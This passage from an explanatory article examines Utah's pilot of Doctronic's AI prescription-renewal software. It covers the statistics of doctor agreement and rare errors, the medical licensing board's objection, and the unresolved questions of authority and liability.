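The second review raised the figure from 91% to 97%. It could not have lowered it, because the second doctor saw only the approvals that the first had questioned. A second doctor reviewing the other approvals would probably have objected to some of them. If the rule had required both doctors to approve, the figure could not have exceeded 91%.

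State officials told the medical licensing board that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, according to the slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. That is reassuring about everyday judgement, but it also means that agreement is only a rough measure of danger. If doctors routinely differ over one renewal in ten, a fault that endangers one patient in 1,000 will barely change the agreement rate.

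It is better to grade how serious each disagreement is, as Doctronic does with a published risk scale. After about three months, Doctronic had rated no disagreement worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the grading covers only disagreements, so, like the British X-ray studies, it leaves out any danger that both the software and the doctor missed.

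An unsafe renewal may harm a patient weeks later, and the company might never hear of it. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the patient's own doctor to a renewal. A hospital doctor who treats a bleed may not know that software renewed the blood thinner. To measure harm, the state would have to follow patients through hospital and pharmacy records and compare them with similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

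The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, argues that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It wants independently validated evidence before any renewal is issued without a doctor. Utah has begun an independent evaluation, which should remove the conflict of interest. But if the evaluators only reread the same conversations, they will still miss anything the software's questions didn't cover.

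### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the doctors find no serious error in the first 250 cases. If the software makes a serious error in a share p of cases, the chance of getting through n independent cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

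Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | True rate could still be | Chance of seeing an error if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% | 12% |
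| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost 100% | 95% |

Ruling out a serious-error rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error, 24 times as many cases as Utah's first two phases combined. If one serious error occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases.

Even these figures overstate the pilot's evidence, because a wrong approval can only be found among the requests that were approved. At the 72% approval rate, 250 requests would yield about 180 approvals. If none of those had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be 1.7%. The rule also assumes that the reviewing doctor would recognise every serious error.

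Removing the doctor after a fixed number of cases also assumes that the program stays the same. Doctronic plans to update the program regularly and train it on clinical outcomes. If, after phase one, the company tunes it to approve more renewals, the 250 reviewed cases will have come from a more cautious version than the one patients use.

Phase three could supply the missing numbers, but slowly. If doctors review 5–10% of renewals, the program would have to handle 300,000 to 600,000 before they had reviewed 30,000.

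The agreement thresholds for other companies don't solve the problem. Legion could meet its first condition with four disagreements in 250, and the true disagreement rate could still be about 3.6%. Nolla must have no serious adverse events, but having none in its first 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of 3%.

### How rare a dangerous renewal might be

Nobody has measured how often a renewal by this software would seriously harm someone, but the early results allow a guess. For about 3% of the renewals that the software recommended, neither doctor accepted the recommendation. If one in 100 of those renewals would have done serious harm, the rate would be three in every 10,000 approvals, or 300 per million. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one such case is about 5% among 180 approvals and about 24% among the roughly 900 approvals in the first two phases combined.

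A small number of cases is enough to find common faults. If the program mishandled one approval in 50, perhaps by misreading labels, there is a 97% chance that 180 approvals would include at least one such case. The first 250 patients are a reasonable test of whether the service works at all, but they can't show that serious harm is rare.

A rate of three in 10,000 might still be acceptable if human renewals were no safer or if many patients would otherwise go without their drugs. The AI policy office points out in its memorandum that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. But the office cites no error rate for either route, and it concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the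 pilot targets. A pharmacist, unlike the software, may also know the patient.

In the service's favor, the office cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed, and a survey in which 22.1% of Utah adults had no primary care provider. Faster renewals could help only some of these people, since others stop taking their medicines because of side effects or cost. After three months the state had no robust evidence of benefit, so it couldn't yet say how many harmful renewals the service might prevent, or how many it would need to prevent to be justified.

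In the memorandum, the office also considered requiring the software to have access to a patient's full medical record or arrange a free video appointment with a doctor. It recommended encouraging both but letting patients refuse, because a strict rule would exclude people with no regular doctor. This choice puts access ahead of reducing misses, and the office made it without estimating the effect on either.

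### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It wrote that each refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this review may spend years on outdated treatment. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the American consumer group Public Citizen also rejects the idea that renewal is low-risk administrative work.

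The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor still approved every renewal, that outside clinicians had vetted the plan, and that the state could cancel the pilot if the software missed its safety benchmarks. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory.

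The first point is a good reason not to stop phase one, during which patients have about as much protection as they would with an ordinary online doctor. But it doesn't address the board's worry about what happens once doctors no longer see each case first. The power to cancel over missed benchmarks is hard to use because the agreement sets no values for them. The board also doesn't say in its letter what evidence would be enough to let the software act alone.

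### Who may set the threshold, and who answers for mistakes

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules only if the agency that regulates the field agrees, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The head of the state's Division of Professional Licensing is a party to the Doctronic agreement. Two officials and a company could therefore decide when a doctor's review was no longer necessary, without a vote by the doctors' board. Doctors know best how a bad renewal can harm a patient, but they don't represent people who can't get an appointment. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board and an advisory group that includes clinicians, legal scholars, a rural health advocate and a legislator.

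Responsibility is also unclear. A doctor's name can appear on a renewal as the prescriber, but the licensing division has agreed not to discipline doctors who rely on the software and have no contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic asserted in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. By contrast, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract for its software's diagnostic errors.

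Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy who now sits on the state's advisory group, notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't worked out who is liable, mostly because the question hasn't come before them. She considers most of the drugs low-risk and worries more that approval for one narrow use will quickly lead to others. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk.

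Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes licensing AI much as states license clinicians, according to TechTarget. Utah is considering a version of this in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training and the state would then monitor a "digital residency." Its other options include evidence from structured clinical trials. For now, State of Utah slides on its medical AI work group list no framework for competence, scope or oversight, and no standard way to report near misses.

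### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

Seven months in, Doctronic was still in phase one, with a doctor approving every renewal. Either fewer than 250 patients had gone through this phase, or the state was keeping full review in place beyond that minimum. The 12-month agreement was due to end in October 2026, but the parties could extend it once, by up to a year.

Meanwhile, the wider programme grew. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.
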